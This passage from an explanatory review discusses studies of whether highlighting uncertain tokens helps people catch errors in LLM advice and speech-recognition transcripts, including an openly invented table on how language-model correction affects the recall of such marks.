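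People who saw scores for reasoning steps searched the web less and opened fewer links, but they did not agree with the model more often. They seem to have used the scores in place of evidence, much as a transcript corrector might rely on the underlining instead of playing the recording.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, found that highlighting had little effect. Their 400 participants answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in each of two jars. They answered each question alone, then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. Some participants saw ordinary advice, while others saw it with uncertain tokens highlighted, with a warning to verify it, or with the answer left for them to work out.

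Highlighting changed people's reliance on the advice less than the other two methods, and it worsened their opinion of the advice. The three methods generally made people follow wrong advice less often, but they also made people follow good advice less often. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes an earlier study, possibly this one, in which highlighting had both of these effects.

The tasks may explain much of the difference from the SUV experiment. A wrong measurement is a single token that someone can look up. In a faulty argument, every word may be a reasonable choice, so token probabilities don't single out the fault, and counting errors inside and outside the marks makes little sense. Bo and colleagues report no such count, and they mention a significant increase in time for the advice without an explicit answer but not for highlighting. Their participants had also committed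 to an answer before seeing the advice, which probably made them more critical of it even without marks.

People's opinions of marks can be much more favourable than these results. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do, Dugan and colleagues, 2024), 104 people rated several ways of showing how factual an answer was, and liked colour-coded phrases best. They trusted these answers more than plain text and found their accuracy easier to check. The colours came from software that estimates whether a statement is factual, which is closer to what a reader wants to know than a token probability. But the study measured ratings, not the errors people caught or the time they took, so it can't show whether the greater trust was justified.

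### Transcripts that a language model has written or corrected

Whisper, the recogniser in Kuhn and colleagues' user study, predicts each token partly from the sound and partly, like a language model, from the words it has already produced, so its errors tend to fit the sentence. The study is the closest evidence here on whether marks help people correct fluent errors, and it found no clear benefit. Kuhn and colleagues say marks also appear ineffective for people who can go over a transcript repeatedly, but they tested only live correction.

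Marks can help more with fluent errors, because a corrector can't find them by reading for sense. If a transcript has "call back on Sunday" where the speaker said "call me back on Monday", the corrector can catch the mistake only by checking the recording or remembering what was said. But a word that fits its sentence is also more likely to get a high confidence score, so it is less likely to be marked.

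Some systems go further and pass the finished transcript or scanned text to a separate language model for correction. This may remove the marked errors first. In this invented example, a transcript has 80 wrong words, and the recogniser's marks cover 48 of them:

| | Before correction by a language model | After |
|---|---|---|
| Marked errors | 48 | 8 |
| Unmarked errors | 32 | 22 |
| All errors | 80 | 30 |
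| Recall of the marks | 60% | 27% |

The transcript is much better, but the remaining marks cover only about a quarter of the errors. If the gain and loss are the same as in the dictation experiment, the marks would lower a corrector's success rate by about 5 points. The corrector would then miss one or two more errors, which is few compared with the 50 corrected automatically, but still a reason to hide the marks on such a transcript.

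The language model can also remove useful signs of error. In the nurse example, the recogniser wrote "call back on a Sunday" and gave both "a" and "Sunday" low scores. A language model that tidied the grammar would delete the "a", removing the awkward phrasing that might have made someone stop. If the interface then showed the language model's own probabilities, "Sunday" might well lose its mark, because it fits the sentence and those probabilities don't measure how well a word matches the sound.

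A designer could avoid part of this problem by keeping the recogniser's scores for words the language model did not change and marking every place where the model added, deleted or replaced something. "Sunday" would keep its underline, and the missing "a" would be marked as a change to check. Kuhn and colleagues marked the recogniser's own output, so their results do not show whether these marks would help correctors.
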